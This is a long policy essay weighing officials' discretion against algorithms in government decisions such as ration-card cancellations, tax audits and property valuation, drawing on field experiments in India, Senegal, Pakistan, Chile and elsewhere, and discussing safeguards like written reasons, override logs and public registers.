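*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India. The regulator had too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as it should, so its officials chose which ones to inspect. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, which has the same title, gives the sample as 960 high-polluting firms in three districts. A lottery assigned 481 of them to get the prescribed minimum of inspections, while the regulator treated the other 479 as before. The researchers required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The inspection rate doubled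 in the first group, but compliance with the pollution rules rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong factories. Duflo and colleagues found that when officials decided for themselves, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the comparison group, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter. The researchers then simulated other policies using a model of the regulator's behaviour, and found that inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model, whereas the slight effect of doubling inspections was measured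 directly in the experiment.

The second study covers many more kinds of work. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, combined a survey of how Nigerian government organisations managed their staff with independent engineers' assessments of how complete the organisations' 4,700 projects were. Most of the projects were construction, such as roads and buildings (Rasul and Rogger, *Managing bureaucrats*). In the working-paper version of the 2018 study, which covers 63 organisations, completion was 18 percent higher where officials had one standard deviation more autonomy. An organisation one standard deviation above average gives its staff more autonomy than roughly five in six others. Organisations that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed less.

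The International Growth Centre, a research organisation that supported the work, reported that the benefits of autonomy were clearest in organisations where more officials had seen corrupt practices (IGC 2014). The finding is the opposite of what one would expect from Klitgaard's formula, and it fits badly with Fukuyama's advice to restrict discretion in weak agencies. Rasul, Rogger and Williams, in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found the same overall pattern for autonomy and monitoring in 3,600 projects in Ghana.

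However, neither country assigned autonomy at random. Ministers may trust organisations that already finish their roads and send monitors to those that don't. In that case, good performance would at least partly cause autonomy, and giving a failing organisation more freedom might achieve nothing.

The third study doesn't have this problem. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat report an experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. These officers buy everyday goods, such as paper and pens, for public offices. Government accountants check the paperwork before releasing payment, and they can delay a purchase by asking for more documents. The researchers gave one group of officers more authority, including more cash to spend and a fixed list of the documents that accountants could demand. They offered a second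 group performance bonuses, gave a third both, and changed nothing for the rest.

Officers who were given more authority but no bonuses paid 9 percent less, without buying worse goods. The savings were larger where accountants tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect, except where accountants did not cause delays. The government saved money by checking less beforehand, even though procurement is a classic opportunity for kickbacks. VoxDev's *Autonomy* concludes that checks before purchase are "probably doing more harm than good" in many places, and that governments should combine greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. Software could help with those audits by picking out unusual prices, and officers would still do the buying.

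Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) used case studies and a comparison of more than 14,000 foreign aid projects by nine agencies. It found that letting field staff use their judgment helped most in unpredictable places and on tasks whose results are hard to measure, while control from headquarters could work well for stable, measurable tasks. Deciding who gets a ration card involves both kinds of task, because it is easy to measure whether somebody's declared income exceeds ₹6 lakh but harder to measure whether a household of day labourers is poor.

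### Compared with what?

Someone who favours automation can accept all these results, because none of the studies compared officials with a good algorithm. The regulator's officials in Gujarat did better than a lottery, which is not a demanding test. Officials in Nigeria and Punjab did better with less monitoring, but the monitoring came from managers and accountants, some of whom were slow or obstructive. Autonomy in Punjab helped most where accountants caused delays, so replacing a slow accountant with software that approves purchases in seconds might save money for the same reason. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An algorithm with readings from sensors in the chimneys might be better than the officials at choosing which factories to inspect.

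This objection is correct about what the studies compared, but a weak agency often has to choose between its officials and whatever software it can afford, specify and maintain, which may be crude. Delhi's income rule resembles the accountants' demands for paperwork more than it resembles a carefully tested model. The Gujarat experiment shows that an agency may gain little from greatly increasing its activity when the added work does not draw on what its officials know.

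That is a good reason not to buy a crude algorithm, but it would not apply if the agency could get a good one. The three studies also do not show that judgment decays, because none of them followed officials after software had taken over their decisions.

A better reply starts with how an agency would check whether its algorithm works. In Gujarat, an algorithm trained on past inspections would learn mostly about factories that officials already suspected. To test it, someone would have to visit a sample of the factories it had passed over and recognise when an owner had switched on a pollution filter just before the visit. Delhi's food department would similarly have to visit a sample of the homes whose cards had been cancelled and be able to tell who had moved out.

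## The view that algorithms are acceptable only under conditions

Some people believe both that inspectors take bribes and that officials who only approve an algorithm's outputs will forget how to judge a case. They tend to accept algorithms only under certain conditions. They disagree about the conditions, and the Delhi family would be treated differently under the two versions of their view.

### Two versions

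In the first version, an algorithm may advise, but a named official decides and stays responsible. Busuioc (2020) argues for this in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, which focuses on systems that inform a human decision, the kind she considers most common in government. The manager who buys a tool is responsible for ensuring that it has been independently vetted, that the agency keeps monitoring it, and that staff are trained to understand it. The official who relies on the tool is responsible for the decision in each case. Neither can hand the duty to give reasons to a vendor. If a tool is so secret or complex that the official cannot question it, the official's presence becomes a "hollow check", so Busuioc wants governments to avoid such tools where people could lose their liberty, welfare or health care.

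In the second version, an algorithm may not refuse or remove anyone until there is a working system for giving people notice and reasons and for hearing their appeals. The Global Center on AI Governance took a similar position when it joined a South African case about an emergency welfare grant. Its lawyers wrote in Daily Maverick that automated systems for social assistance must be "reliable, transparent and capable of being meaningfully challenged". They imagine an unemployed man whose relatives send money to his bank account for his aunt's funeral. He then applies for the grant, and an automated check of his account rejects him because he received funds, without anyone asking him what the money was for.

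Amnesty International goes further and wants governments to assess the effect on human rights before they introduce such a system and for as long as they run it. It says governments should not deploy a system that poses significant risks they cannot sufficiently reduce.

Under the first version, an officer in Delhi would look at the family's file and sign the cancellation. The file contains the brother's salary but nothing about his move, so she would probably sign in good faith and be wrong. Under the second, software could send the family a letter without an official's involvement, and the family could reply that he has left. The second version catches this mistake because the family knows what the file leaves out. It also lets software approve applications without an official, since a wrongful approval takes nothing from the applicant. In Delhi, however, the quota is full, so a wrongful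 approval keeps somebody who is waiting from getting a card.

The first version is better for people who don't reply, such as a widow who cannot read the letter and needs an official to examine her case without being asked.

One weakness of Amnesty's test is that it applies only to the algorithm. If inspectors wrongly remove as many families as the software would, banning the software would not reduce wrongful removals. Transparency International's *Algorithms in public administration* (2021) proposes, more fairly, that institutions using algorithms should meet the same standards as institutions where people decide. Inspectors would then have to give written reasons too.

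### Seven safeguards

Both versions depend on administrative safeguards that somebody has to staff.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to catch | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Faults that every office assumes another is fixing | A senior official with the power to suspend the system |
| A written reason | A wrong record or a badly drafted rule | A tool simple enough to explain, and letters people can read |
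| An override log | Reviewers who approve everything | A field on the screen, and a supervisor who studies the entries |
| Payment continued until a hearing | Hunger while an appeal is pending | Hearing officers, and money for payments that prove undue |
| A public register | Systems that outsiders don't know exist | A few days' work per system, and a body that can chase agencies |
| Contract terms giving the state data and code | Dependence on a vendor to explain or repair the tool | A procurement lawyer, and an engineer who can read the code |
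| Outside audit | Patterns of error that no single complaint would reveal | Statisticians, field staff and access to records |

Some of these conditions are harder to meet than they look. An algorithm's owner, for example, has to be a post and not just a person. Chile's freedom-of-information watchdog, the Consejo para la Transparencia, asked the country's science ministry about a system called the Open Data Robot. According to the watchdog's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026), the ministry replied that a previous minister's office had developed the system and left in March 2022, and that the ministry had no documents, agreements or reports about it. Naming a junior clerk as the owner would be no better, because she could be blamed for a system she had no power to switch off.

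A reason for a decision is useful only if people can tell from it what to correct. Puranoticia's *Consejo para la Transparencia alerta sobre la IA y los algoritmos* gives the example of a family whose income record does not yet reflect a lost job. If the agency sends only the result, the family can hardly know which figure to dispute. Instructions on how to apply do not replace an explanation of the decision. *Advancing the service-oriented transition of smart cities*, a 2026 evaluation of an automated approval platform, rated the platform poor on disclosure because it offered step-by-step instructions but did not reveal how its algorithms decided.

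This safeguard also limits what an agency can buy. Engineers can attach a second program to a complex model to explain its results, but Busuioc points out that the explanation is an approximation and may rely on different variables from the model. A family could then receive a clear but false reason. Busuioc prefers models simple enough to need no such program, and cites research in which models with two or three variables predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts, which has 137 variables. If that also holds for welfare fraud, which would need to be tested, agencies would lose little accuracy by insisting on tools they can explain.

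An agency needs few resources to keep an override log. Felipe Pacheco, a Chilean specialist in trust and safety for AI models, suggests in El Mostrador's *El Estado usa algoritmos que nadie fiscaliza* (2026) that agencies count how often the reviewing official contradicts the algorithm. If this never happens, he says, the supervision is decorative. That is a good rule of thumb for a fraud score, but it is too strict for a check that finds one identity number on two cards, where an honest reviewer might rarely disagree. Officials who learn that zero looks bad can also reverse a few cases at random, so a supervisor has to read the reasons for the overrides as well as count them.

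Continuing payment until a hearing is probably the most valuable safeguard for a poor family, but it is expensive, and the case for it is stronger when more of the algorithm's flags are wrong. Suppose a department flags 10,000 cards, each worth ₹1,000 of grain a month, and hearings take three months. If a fifth of the flags are wrong, the safeguard saves 2,000 entitled families from losing grain worth ₹6 million in total, but it also gives ₹24 million worth to 8,000 households that are not entitled to it. It is worth the cost only if a rupee of grain matters at least four times as much to a family wrongly cut off as it does to the state. If only one flag in 20 is wrong, the grain must matter at least 19 times as much.

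It does not help the man with the funeral money, because he is a new applicant with no payment to continue. An agency could pay new applicants provisionally, but that would attract more false claims than continuing payments to existing recipients.

An agency's ability to examine its own algorithm depends on the contract. Chile's standard terms for buying AI projects, issued in 2022, let the purchasing agency request an independent audit of how the algorithm works. Without such terms, a vendor's rights can become a reason for secrecy, as they did in Telangana. But a government that has access may still deny it to the public. The regional government of Galicia, in Spain, is withholding the model it uses to match unemployed people with jobs. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that one of the government's arguments is that publication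 would deprive it of its "return on investment".

Outside auditors can sometimes test an algorithm without seeing its code. ProPublica, an American news organisation, tested COMPAS by comparing people's scores with whether they later reoffended, which was possible because it could obtain both the scores and the outcomes. Amnesty spent a year designing and attempting an audit of Samagra Vedika, but could not complete it because neither the developers nor the state gave it the access it needed.

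Not every tool needs all seven conditions. Carlos Amunátegui, a law professor who also spoke to El Mostrador, distinguishes systems that follow explicit rules, such as those for filing a tax return, from neural networks that look for suspicious taxpayers. He would require certification before an agency uses a neural network. This is sensible, although an income limit in a simple rule can still wrongly remove a great many people, as in Delhi. The written reason is the main safeguard when a tool applies a fixed rule, whereas a statistical score needs an audit.

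### What human review costs

Pacheco also complains that the official who is supposed to supervise the algorithm has neither the time to review hundreds of cases nor the authority to contradict it. A department can grant that authority with a circular, but it would have to spend money to give the official more time.

A department whose algorithm flags 10,000 cases a month might have five reviewing officers, each working 160 hours. Together they have 48,000 minutes, or 4.8 minutes a case. In that time an officer can open the file and confirm that the tax record exists, but she cannot telephone the family, let alone visit. If a proper review takes 40 minutes, the department needs 400,000 minutes a month, or about 42 officers.

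With five officers, the department can properly review 1,200 cases a month, or 12 percent of those flagged. If it also promises that nobody will lose a card without a full review, the backlog grows by 8,800 cases a month. The department must then hire 37 more people, flag fewer cases, or break the promise.

Whether hiring is worthwhile depends on how often the flags are wrong. If an officer costs ₹400 an hour, a 40-minute review costs about ₹267. A family that wrongly loses its card and needs six months to get it back loses ₹6,000 of grain, at the same ₹1,000 a month. Reviews therefore save families more than they cost the department if more than about one flag in 22 is wrong, on the generous assumption that a review always finds the mistake. An error rate above that would surprise few people. The department may still refuse to hire, because the reviews come out of its budget and the losses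 from errors don't.

If the department won't hire more staff, it has to choose which cases get a 40-minute review. Approvals don't need one, and neither do flags that the family accepts, for instance because the card belongs to someone who has died. The department could write to all 10,000 households first and fully review every case in which somebody objects. If one in ten objects, those reviews take 40,000 minutes, which leaves enough time for 200 more. Those should go to households that don't reply and have the most to lose or the weakest evidence against them, such as an old woman living alone whom the software matched to a car owner by name.

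This still leaves 8,800 households that did not answer and whose cases no officer has properly examined. Some are guilty, some have moved, and some never got the letter. If 5 percent of them are entitled to their cards, removing them all would wrongly exclude 440 families a month. The department could reduce the damage by restoring any card immediately on request, without a new application, and handling the paperwork later. If it does not, the stricter rule is right, and the number of officers should determine how many cases the algorithm may flag for removal, which is 1,200 for five officers.

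Ministries usually do this the other way round. They run the check on the whole database and then ask the staff to cope.

### Chile's attempt at a public register

Keeping a register takes much less labour than reviewing cases. GobLab, a laboratory at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez that runs a public repository of government algorithms, has designed a transparency sheet for agencies to complete. The sheet has 44 questions, according to a presentation by GobLab's director, Hermosilla (2026), in *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información*. If each question takes half an hour, describing one system takes 22 hours. The *Informe nacional de Chile* reports that GobLab counted 117 public algorithms in 2024, so at that rate one officer could describe them all in about 16 months. The hypothetical food department would need more than twice that labour every month to review its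 cases properly.

Chile is a favourable place to try this. The World Bank classes it as a high-income country, and it ranked first of 19 countries in a Latin American index of AI development. Since 2024, its transparency council has recommended that agencies describe their automated systems in a special section of their websites. In September 2025 the council tested how well this was working by posing as a member of the public and sending information requests to 18 agencies that seemed to use such systems for benefits or services.

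Ten of the 18 agencies the council asked reported a total of 14 systems, one of which was no longer in use. The systems included a model that helps assess complaints about sick leave and an algorithm that assigns children to schools. Of the other eight agencies, two hospitals replied that what the council had asked about was not an automated decision system, and an agricultural agency said it did not know whether it had one. Six of the 18 answered late or incompletely. Five agencies said they had no progress, results or audit reports for seven of the systems, even though the standard contract terms had allowed for audits since 2022.

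Agencies did worse at publishing on their websites than at answering requests. Six of the nine agencies with a system in use had not created the special section. Ten agencies in central government had created it, but only three published anything there. The other seven declared that they had no such systems, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026). That may well be true, but readers cannot tell from an empty section whether an agency checked for systems before declaring none.

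By November 2026 the council was preparing an official catalogue of the state's systems. Commentary published a year earlier had mentioned such a catalogue only as a hope. The council had also ordered the government to release the 125 variables behind a score used to set priorities in a programme for children at risk. It can require an agency to answer, which a university laboratory cannot do, and this power probably matters more than the design of the form. In 2019, researchers requested information about seven automated systems, and only one request produced a complete answer.

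A rich government can publish a register of algorithms that omits the systems people most want to know about. The Basque government in Spain lists 17 systems in its catalogue, but El Salto's *Casi la mitad de los algoritmos del Gobierno Vasco usan Microsoft* (2026) found that none of the entries documented an audit and that the catalogue left out the tools Basque police use to score risks and analyse recordings.

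The Chilean evaluation measured disclosure but not whether anyone got a wrong decision reversed. A journalist can use a register to work out where to look, but a family that has lost a benefit still needs the reason for the decision and a hearing.

### Countries without the institutions

Abungu (2022), a Kenyan legal scholar, objects that these safeguards suit countries that already work well. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Discrimination in Developing Countries*, he asks how governments can stop algorithms from discriminating against protected groups. He thinks some proposed remedies are promising, but that the vast majority of developing countries cannot implement them because they lack three things: a habit of transparency, including regular statistics on how protected groups fare; organisations outside government that pay attention to algorithms; and an executive branch or independent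 office that actively looks for discrimination.

Without these, he argues, the law leaves detection to the injured person. That was barely tolerable when people made the decisions, because a victim could sometimes show what had influenced an official. It is much harder to show which of an algorithm's inputs caused the harm. A woman in Telangana who loses her ration card cannot know whether the software removes widows more often than it removes other people. To find out, someone would need the department's records and reliable figures on how many widows are poor.

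This is a strong argument against relying on outside audit in a weak state, but it is weaker against the other safeguards. A department can put the brother's name and salary in a letter, and keep supplying grain until it has read the reply, without national statistics or an equality commission. It needs clerks, postage and a minister who will pay for both. Telangana also had more of the foundation Abungu describes than one might expect, since both reporters and Amnesty looked into Samagra Vedika, although they lacked access to it.

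Abungu still wants governments, donors and activists to invest in making remedies work in poor countries. Agencies must decide what to do in the years before that investment produces results. Under the second version of the conditional view, an agency that cannot hear appeals must not let an algorithm remove anyone. It could still use software to approve applications, or to find poor families who have never applied. Removals would remain with the inspector who takes bribes. Supporters of automation would object that this does serious harm for the sake of a principle, and their objection is reasonable if the inspector's victims cannot appeal either.

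### When safeguards become paperwork

Jennifer Pahlka, an American writer on government technology, argues in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) that sensible safeguards become rigid as they pass down through a cautious bureaucracy. Her main example is an American information security law that lists about 300 controls, from which a competent team should pick the ones that suit its software. In practice, teams have to implement all of them, which can add months or years and takes time away from testing.

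Pahlka attributes this to the approval process. Several layers of managers must approve a launch, most of them cannot judge which controls matter, and any one of them can block a shorter list. Managers take a personal risk if they accept a shorter list and something goes wrong, but none if they insist on all 300 controls. Each office also makes the guidance it receives from above slightly stricter. Pahlka expected the same to happen to the rules on AI that President Biden issued in 2023, and feared that safeguards would turn into "barricades". She noted that consulting the public through the usual federal procedure takes four years on average, by which time the technology is out of date. One official had already tried to ban researchers from using "algorithms" on health data, apparently without realising that all data analysis uses them.

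Pahlka accepts that government use of AI needs constraints, but she would put capacity first. She complains that officials argue endlessly about how strict the rules should be and neglect the skills of the people who apply them. She compares this to perfecting a car's safety features while ignoring whether anyone can drive.

Pahlka's cascade could easily happen in a food department. The written reason could become a standard paragraph about "ineligibility as per records", a consultant could copy last year's impact assessment, and the register entry could come from the vendor's brochure. The department would meet every requirement on paper, and the family still wouldn't know about the brother's salary. A weak agency may be more prone to this than the American ones Pahlka describes, since it has fewer people who can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

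One reply that seems right is that her examples all concern caution that stops governments from using technology, while Delhi ordered the cancellation of nearly 180,000 cards at once. A nervous official there may worry more about an auditor finding a rich family on the list than about a poor family dropping off it. For such an official, the safe choice is to follow the algorithm's flag. Loosening the rules would not make the official more careful, but a rule keeping the card valid until somebody hears the family would at least change what happens when the official does nothing.

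Safeguards also differ in how easily an agency can fake them. Officials can write an impact assessment that nobody reads, and nobody outside the agency will notice for years. They cannot pretend to continue a benefit, because the family finds out at the ration shop whether it gets its grain. They also cannot pretend to send a letter naming the person and the figure behind a decision, because the family knows whether it received one. An agency with few staff should therefore start with those two safeguards and an owner who can suspend the system, and leave long assessments until it has people who can write and check them. This concedes a good deal to Pahlka, but waiting for capacity before imposing any conditions would leave families unprotected from systems already running.

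## Who decides better, the official or the algorithm?

How much money an agency should spend on letters and hearings depends partly on how often its algorithm is wrong and how often the official it replaces would have been wrong. Agencies seldom measure both. Senegal's tax administration has let economists compare officials with algorithms on two tasks. Inspectors were better at choosing which firms to audit, and an algorithm was much better at valuing houses in Dakar.

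### Choosing which firms to audit

Until 2017, Senegal's tax inspectors chose every firm they audited. They used rules of thumb, such as avoiding small or recently audited firms, but had no formula. From 2018, economists and the tax administration used a risk score to choose about half of the firms to audit, while the inspectors chose the rest.

In *How to target enforcement at scale*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) built the score by comparing what each firm declared with what others had recorded about it, such as customs data on its imports and treasury data on its government contracts. If the government had paid a firm 80 million CFA francs and the firm declared sales of 50 million, its score would get worse. They also looked for firms whose declarations were unusual compared with those of similar firms. They avoided machine learning, partly because the administration had few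 records of past audits to train a model on, and partly because they wanted inspectors to understand the formula.

The experiment covered two kinds of audit. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and can keep asking for documents for up to a year. In a desk audit, one inspector checks the firm's returns from the office, and the firm may never find out. Each tax unit chose half of its full audits, and the other half were selected using the score. For desk audits, each inspector chose 45 percent of her cases, another 45 percent were selected using the score, and the last 10 percent were drawn by lottery.

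In September 2025, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reported that inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to conduct the audits the algorithm had selected, and that these audits detected 89 percent less evasion. A later version of the abstract gives 17 points and 47 percent. It accompanies the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), which the World Bank put online in January 2026. That month Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who check such packages for the Bank, ran the code from the third submission and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. Bachas and colleagues' discussion paper at the Centre for Economic Policy Research still has the older figures.

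Neither the Bank's record nor its check explains why 89 percent became 47. The estimate had also changed before. In the 2022 version, the payments that inspectors demanded from firms were statistically equivalent under the two methods. A 2024 abstract by Brockmeyer still reported that both methods detected a similar amount of evasion, with the algorithm's audits taking less time and fewer staff. A few very large cases often account for much of the money in an audit programme, so counting them differently might explain the changes, but that is a guess. The algorithm's audits did not detect more evasion overall than the inspectors' audits in any of these versions, so it seems reasonable to trust the direction of the result but be wary of its size.

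The result also doesn't show how well the algorithm would have done if inspectors had taken its choices seriously. If inspectors conducted 70 of every 100 audits they chose themselves and 53 of every 100 the algorithm chose, the algorithm's list would yield 24 percent less even if every audit found the same amount. So if the 47 percent figure counts audits that never took place as finding nothing, inspectors' reluctance could account for a good part of it. The experiment did not change their pay or career prospects, so nothing stopped them from working harder on their own cases.

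The inspectors also chose bigger firms, with revenues 50 to 80 percent larger on average in the 2022 version, and bigger firms can hide more money. A formula could easily copy that preference. But Bachas and colleagues found that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately, which suggests that the score's simplicity was not the main problem.

The algorithm did not reduce corruption either, which weakens the case for automating decisions to prevent bribery. An inspector who cannot choose the firm can still bargain with whichever firm he gets.

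### Valuing houses in Dakar

Property owners in Senegal owe a yearly tax on what their property would rent for on the market. The administration rarely knows that amount, because most rental agreements are informal, many families inherit houses without paperwork, and notaries had reported only about 2,000 sales in ten years. In the parts of Dakar that the second experiment covered, only about 15 percent of owners were on the tax roll.

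Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, tested three ways of setting property values during the city's first digital property census. Sarr, who works at Senegal's finance ministry, was also part of the audit study. The census covered more than 41,600 properties in 94 neighbourhoods, and 268 temporary employees of the tax administration did the fieldwork after four days of training. A lottery split the neighbourhoods evenly into two groups. In one group, the officials asked occupants about the rent and made their own estimate if they got no believable answer. In the other, they entered 18 features visible from outside, such as the type of cladding, and a formula calculated the value, which the officials did not see.

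The researchers then valued the second group of properties again with a simpler formula that needed nothing from the officials:

ln(annual rental value) = α + β × ln(built area) + γ × floors + a constant for the neighbourhood

Satellite images supplied the ground area of each building. The number of floors came from other fieldwork, but better images could supply it, and the main results held without it. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a house's built area raises its value by the same percentage whatever its size, if all else is equal. The increase was about 43 percent in the version that includes the visible features, but only about 28 percent when the researchers fitted the same kind of formula to the officials' own valuations.

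To find out which method came closest, the researchers hired licensed real estate assessors, who charged ten times the officials' daily fee. The researchers used the assessors' valuations of 4,916 properties to fit the formulas, then compared the methods on the 2,289 properties in the census neighbourhoods that had all the necessary data.

| | Officials' judgment | Formula with officials' inputs | Formula without them |
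|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the assessors' value, in millions of CFA francs | about 8.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Average deviation from the median tax rate | 143% | 60% | 46% |
| Tax rate on the cheapest fifth (4.4% by law) | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Tax rate on the most expensive fifth (8.6% by law) | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Share of all tax due from the top tenth | 49.9% | 63.3% | 66.9% |

The formula reduced the average error by 45 percent with officials' inputs and by 56 percent without them. The 18 extra features had improved the predictions when assessors recorded them, but the officials recorded them badly enough to make the formula worse. They did especially badly with cladding, which came in six types that are hard to tell apart without training.

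The formulas were also fairer in two senses. Horizontal equity means that owners of similar properties owe similar tax. Differences between officials accounted for 34 percent of the variation in the size of the errors when officials used their own judgment, but 9 percent when a formula used data they supplied. Vertical equity means that owners of more expensive properties owe more. The officials typically valued the cheapest fifth of properties at 83 percent of the assessors' figure and the most expensive fifth at 23 percent. At that rate, a villa that would rent for 40 million francs a year might go on the tax roll at about 9 million.

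### Ignorance, not bribes

The evidence is against bribery as the explanation for the villa's valuation, though a reader of Klitgaard will suspect it. After the census, the researchers showed officials a photograph of an expensive house, told them the neighbourhood and asked what it would rent for. Nobody could gain from a low answer, yet on average the officials gave 31 percent of the assessors' value. In the field, they undervalued expensive properties whether or not they had met the owner. Among the most expensive fifth of properties, their typical valuation was 31 percent of the assessors' figure when they had met the owner and 20 percent when they had not. Bribery would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference may be due to chance. The officials also had less to offer in return for a bribe than most tax collectors, because a different administration delivered the bills and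 collected the money.

The officials did not know what villas cost. About half of the officials were tenants, and their average rent was in the bottom 5 percent of market values. Some may have taken bribes, but bribery cannot explain most of the pattern.

The officials had biases as well. They valued the same house 31 percent lower when the researchers told them that the owner in a photograph was retired. Retired owners in the survey were no poorer than others and their houses were no cheaper, but 42 percent of the officials thought it unfair for a retired owner to pay the tax at all.

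Training and practice seem unlikely to make officials more accurate cheaply. Half of the officials saw a fact sheet about property values in Dakar before they looked at the photographs, and they did no better than the rest. Officials who had worked more days or visited more properties were no more accurate, but nobody ever told them the correct value of a house they had just visited, and people learn little from practice without feedback. A long apprenticeship with an assessor might work, but it would be expensive.

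Hiring better officials would help somewhat. The officials were significantly less accurate than the formula with officials' inputs until the researchers dropped the worst 39 percent of them. Officials with at least three years of higher education were more likely to be in the better group. But without the assessors' values, the administration would not have known whom to drop.

### The cheapest houses and the benchmark

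The officials did have one advantage with the cheapest fifth of properties. Both formulas typically valued these at nearly a quarter more than the assessors did, whereas the officials valued them a little too low. At the rates in the table, the owner of a small house that would rent for 1 million francs a year should pay 44,000 francs. She would pay 38,000 under the officials' valuation and 54,000 under the formula without their inputs. Knebelmann and colleagues still found the officials' valuations less accurate overall for these properties, because they varied so much. The difference between the methods was smaller where the official had met the owner or where the property was rented, which suggests that visits to cheap houses do produce useful information.

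If the government's priority is to avoid overcharging poor owners, the researchers suggest leaving the cheapest fifth of houses to officials and using the formula for the rest. The administration first has to predict which houses are in the cheapest fifth. The prediction misses 17 percent of these houses, which the formula would then overtax.

One weakness of the experiment is that the assessors' values are expert opinions, not actual rents. The formulas were fitted to those values, which gave them an advantage in predicting them. The researchers partly addressed this by testing the formulas on properties they had not used to fit them, and the results barely changed. But assessors may still generally value expensive houses too high. Their values had a correlation of 0.74 with the rents the census recorded for fully rented properties, but values that were consistently too high could show the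 same correlation. In an earlier survey, owners who gave a figure valued their properties at 4.1 million francs on average, while the assessors' average for a larger sample was 10.7 million. Owners have a reason to give low figures when asked about property tax. Still, if the assessors' values were too high, the officials were less wrong than they appear. The result on similar houses is more reliable, because neighbours would still have received very different bills even if every assessor had overvalued properties by the same percentage.

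The formula that needed no inputs from officials produced more accurate tax bills than officials' judgment did. The assessed tax was 68 percent higher, but payments were only 15 percent higher, and only about a quarter of owners paid anything.

### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Choosing firms to audit | Valuing houses |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Highly skilled tax inspectors | Temporary staff with four days' training |
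| Benchmark | Evasion that inspectors found in the firms they audited | Assessors' values for a representative sample |
| Task | Work out what a firm is hiding | Estimate a rent that depends mostly on size and neighbourhood |
| Data | Outside records for about 28 percent of taxpayers | Satellite measurements for 93 percent of plots |

The experiments differ in all four ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. Evidence from within each experiment and from other countries gives some idea.

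Skill matters, since the better officials in Dakar roughly matched the formula that used officials' inputs. Skilled staff can also know things that nobody has put in a database, including things about each other. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Cermeno Leon and Ferreira (2026) studied the unit that handles sanctions at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Managers there had matched complex cases to experienced analysts, and productivity fell when software assigned the cases instead.

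A good benchmark lets an agency fit its formula to the right answers. The economists in the audit study had no such answers, so they chose warning signs based on international practice. Even a large archive of past audits would have covered only the firms that inspectors had picked. Pakistan's data avoid this problem because its tax authority chose audits completely at random in some years. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, used those years to estimate what an audit of each taxpayer would recover immediately, how it would change the taxpayer's later payments, and what it would cost. They then applied their model to years when the authority had chosen at least some of its targets. The real programme lost almost 173,000 rupees per audit, about $1,700, while they estimated that theirs would have gained 285,000. Aiming for long-run deterrence also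 did better than aiming for quick recoveries, but an inspector under pressure to bring in money this year may not consider deterrence.

This suggests that an algorithm can choose audits well if it has a fair sample to learn from. But the Pakistani comparison was simulated, so inspectors had no chance to put off the algorithm's cases, as inspectors in Senegal did. The formula in Dakar also didn't depend on anyone's cooperation once the data were in, because the calculation completes the valuation, whereas inspectors still have to carry out an audit after the computer picks the firm.

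The effect of the task's complexity is harder to separate from the effect of the data. Size and neighbourhood explain 86 percent of the variation in the assessors' values, so a formula can do well without details such as the quality of the kitchen. Detecting evasion, however, depends on finding sales that a firm has deliberately left unrecorded, which an inspector can look for by visiting and asking questions.

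The best evidence concerns how much data is available, because the inspectors, the score and the task stay the same across the comparison. In the 2022 version of the audit study, the score was more likely than the inspectors to uncover evasion where outside records existed, and less likely where there were none. When Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) registered the trial as *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, they were already asking whether the best amount of discretion depends on how much of this information exists. But larger firms are more likely to have outside records, so some of the difference may be due to firm size.

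### Finding the poor

Welfare agencies have a harder data problem than tax offices, because the people they look for often have no payslips, tax returns or addresses. Many developing countries use a proxy means test, which predicts a household's poverty from observable traits such as housing, education, occupation and assets. An interviewer might record a tin roof, no fridge and a mother who left school at ten, and a formula would turn these answers into an estimate of what the household can spend. The test wrongly excludes some poor households, since a family with a fridge may still be short of food, and wrongly includes some that are not poor.

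During the pandemic, Togo needed to pay people without visiting them. Its Novissi programme used satellite images to find poorer districts and then mobile phone records to predict which subscribers were poor. Devpolicy, a development policy blog, reports that in rural areas this identified 47 percent of poor people, compared with 33 percent when the choice depended only on where people lived. These figures compare the method with a crude rule, so they don't show whether it would choose better than officials who knew the villages.

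Phone records did worse in Bangladesh, where they were compared with a stronger method. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) found that targeting by phone data identified 32 percent of the poorest households there, while a proxy means test identified 52 percent. Both methods used machine learning, so the difference came from the data. A family's roof and education predicted its spending better than its phone calls did. But phone data are much cheaper to collect, and could still be the better choice for a government that has to screen millions of people.

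In Dakar, the remote data did better than the data officials entered. A visit adds little when a satellite can already measure most of what matters, but otherwise somebody has to go and record what they see correctly. Neither case therefore shows that visits are useful or useless in general.

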